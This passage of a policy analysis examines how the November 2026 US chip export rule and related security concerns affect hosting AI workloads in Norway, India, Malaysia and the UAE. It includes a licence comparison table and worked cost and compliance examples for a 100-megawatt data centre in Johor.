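Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said it would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar was talking about manufacturing, so his remarks don't establish whether Malaysia would defend a data-centre operator with Chinese customers, but they suggest that it won't ban such customers on Washington's behalf.

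Investors were already nervous before BIS published the rule. On 13 November Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cited bankers who said about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. Four days later, shares in MN Holdings, one of the affected companies, fell by as much as 19 per cent during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that money had not left the market but that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

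One of Mustaffa's industry sources, a former manager of a Malaysian project, said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, and that half of the capacity was meant for Chinese clients. His estimate is hard to check, and Mustaffa's other sources expected data centres with established customers and a wider range of services to do better. But if he is even partly right, Malaysia may soon have power contracts and half-finished buildings without tenants. A US operator, which needs no destination licence, could take them over and start sooner than it could on an empty plot.

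### Four workloads

A developer might use the site to serve an open-weight model, serve a closed one, train an unreleased frontier model or only store an encrypted backup. The next table assumes that no company involved has a Chinese parent or is on the Entity List, and that Chinese customers stay below the limit in section 744.24. The closed model is an ordinary commercial one that a rival would like to steal but that newer models will overtake within about a year.

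| Country and chip owner | Serve an open-weight model | Serve a closed model | Train an unreleased frontier model | Keep an encrypted backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, US or Norwegian company | No licence | No licence | No licence, security doubtful | No licence |
| India, US or Indian company | No licence | No licence, strong safeguards needed | No licence, **fails on security** | No licence |
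| Malaysia, US company | No licence, monthly reports | No licence, monthly reports and strong safeguards | No licence, **fails on security** | No licence |
| Malaysia, Malaysian company | **Licence** | **Licence**, strong safeguards needed | **Licence**, **fails on security** | No licence |
| UAE, listed US company | No licence, war risk | No licence, strong safeguards and war risk | No licence, **fails on security** | No licence |
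| UAE, G42 | No licence until 6 April 2027, war risk | No licence until then, **fails on security** | No licence until then, **fails on security** | No licence |

Licensing depends on the chips, so it is the same for the first three workloads in each row. BIS no longer has a separate control on model weights, so sending an ordinary closed model to any of these countries normally needs no licence. A backup needs no AI chips, and properly encrypted storage outside the arms-embargoed countries isn't an export.

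An open-weight model is the easiest to host because its weights are already public and don't need protection from theft. The operator still has to protect the chips and its customers' data. If a bank has trained the model further on its own records, that version is a closed model and belongs in the next column.

Training an unreleased frontier model is the hardest case. The site would hold the developer's newest weights and research methods, perhaps for months, and current AI chips can't protect them from someone who controls the building. The US government might not have reviewed the model yet, since the review set up in June is voluntary and takes place before release. In Norway, the developer would at least be relying on a NATO ally with little reason to seize an American model. But Russian or Chinese intelligence might recruit a technician there, and the strictest protection, SL5, is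 still a goal even in the United States. Norway is therefore a doubtful training site, but the only one of the four a developer could reasonably consider.

The amount of power needed for training makes the choice of country harder, because the countries with the largest projects do not meet the security requirements for training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call 100 megawatts large but "no longer frontier-training scale", so the developer would need a bigger site or several linked ones to train a frontier model. According to ORF Middle East's *Building AI into the Energy Future*, India and the UAE have gigawatt-scale projects, while Malaysia's are often tens to hundreds of megawatts.

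G42 is unsuitable for hosting closed models because it can't act as a check on the UAE government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. If the government wanted the weights, the developer could hardly expect G42's guards to keep government officers out. A listed US company would be a somewhat better operator because its managers answer to a board and courts in the US, though its local staff could still come under pressure. Renting from such a company wouldn't remove the danger of an Iranian strike, so the developer would also need somewhere else to run the model.

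India and Malaysia need strong safeguards for a different reason. Neither is a US treaty ally, and a developer has less assurance about what their intelligence services would do, although neither country has an obvious plan to take American models. India's Information Technology Act also lets the government order companies to help decrypt data, with prison terms of up to seven years for refusing. So if the developer keeps even an encrypted backup in India, nobody at its Indian subsidiary should be able to obtain the key.

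Storing a backup with a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia would be a poor idea, even though the encryption provision seems to allow it. The provision bars storage in a D:5 country but not storage elsewhere by a company from one. The company's owner could copy the encrypted file and keep it until someone could break the encryption or steal the key.

### A closed model in Johor, with a US operator

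Suppose a US cloud company builds the 100-megawatt site in Johor and buys 50,000 GB200s. Because it is headquartered in the US, it is exempt from the destination licence as long as its supplier files the monthly reports. It could lose the exemption if the supplier misses a report, so it should write the reporting duty into the purchase contract.

The company can provide up to 300 of the 50,000 chips, or 0.6 per cent, to customers with Chinese parent companies before it needs a licence under section 744.24.

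Next, the developer sends its trillion-parameter model to Johor. This export normally needs no licence, as long as the operator and its contractors aren't on the Entity List. The developer keeps the decryption keys in the United States, and Malaysian technicians replace parts under escort.

Malaysia's permit rule applies when chips leave the country. At the failure rate cited earlier, about 225 chips would break each year, and the company might want to send them to the manufacturer for repair. The company should apply for permits before the first shipment and keep spare chips in Johor.

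The project is lawful, but it may not be cheaper. If building costs and wages in Malaysia are as low as in the earlier example, the yearly saving compared with a US site is:

$36 million (building) + $7.5 million (staff) − $21 million (dearer electricity) = $22.5 million

Hosting in Johor would save $22.5 million a year, or 2.3 per cent of the yearly cost. With an open-weight model, the company could keep most of that saving. With a closed model, 100 extra security and compliance staff would cost $15 million a year, and safeguards that cut the chips' output by 2 per cent would cost another $20 million. The site would then cost $12.5 million a year more than one in the US. A US company should therefore serve a closed model from Johor only if it can start earlier there or wants to be close to customers in the region.

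### The same model with a local operator and a large Chinese customer

Now suppose a Malaysian company owns the site. It rents 40,000 GB200s to the US developer and the other 10,000 to a Chinese company that wants to train a language model.

The Malaysian company needs a licence for all 50,000 chips because of the destination, even though an American customer will use most of them. It also needs one under section 744.24 because the Chinese customer's 10,000 chips, at 40,000 TPP each, provide 400 million TPP, 33 times the limit. BIS reviews applications under that section case by case, so a refusal isn't certain, but the Malaysian company would have to explain why BIS should let a Chinese company train a model on that many chips.

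Dropping the Chinese customer would remove only the second problem, because the operator would still need the destination licence. Spread over the life of the site, the cost of a three-month wait would roughly equal the $22.5 million yearly saving. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day exemption for chips that were already in transit when the rule took effect, which would end on about 19 December. If the Chinese company wanted the chips for a commercial recommender system, section 744.24 would not apply, but the destination requirement still would.

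The operator could also split the project into two data centres with separate networks and apply for each. BIS could then approve the US developer's site and refuse the other, though it might treat the sites as linked if they shared work or data. The bigger problem with a shared site is that both customers would depend on one operator, so the US developer would also suffer if BIS put that operator on the Entity List because of its Chinese business.

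Even with both licences, the developer should not put its closed model in the same building as the Chinese customer, which may have engineers on the site and which the operator has a financial reason to keep happy. If the developer shares the site, it should require a separate building with its own guards and network, no staff who work for both customers, and the right to leave if BIS lists the operator. It would then be paying for most of what a US operator would provide, while still having to wait for the licence.

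### What would change these results

A change in the electricity price would affect a site's costs, but not its security or whether a licence is needed. Each cent per kilowatt-hour changes the annual cost by about $7 million, so the Malaysian tariff would have to fall by nearly 2 cents before the US operator could serve a closed model in Johor as cheaply as at home. In India, a price 2 cents higher would offset about a quarter of the tax holiday's value.

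A different threat would change the security results but not the licences. If the closed model were as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5, foreign intelligence services would have much more reason to steal it. Serving it from India, Malaysia or the UAE would then fail on security, and serving it from Norway would become doubtful. Chips that resisted physical attack would improve security in every country and might make training in Norway acceptable. Peace in the Gulf would make a US company's site in the UAE much more attractive, but G42 would still be tied to the Emirati government.

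The licensing results could change fastest because BIS is still taking comments on the November rule and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. If India joined the list, an Indian operator would need a licence, while a US one could rely on monthly reports, as in Malaysia. If Malaysia left the list, the local operator could serve the US developer without a licence but would still need one to serve the Chinese customer.

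The AI Diffusion Rule's list of favoured countries would have given Norway an advantage over the other three. If BIS brought back a similar control on closed weights, it would affect American operators too. A US company in Johor might be free to install its chips but need permission to load its own model onto them.
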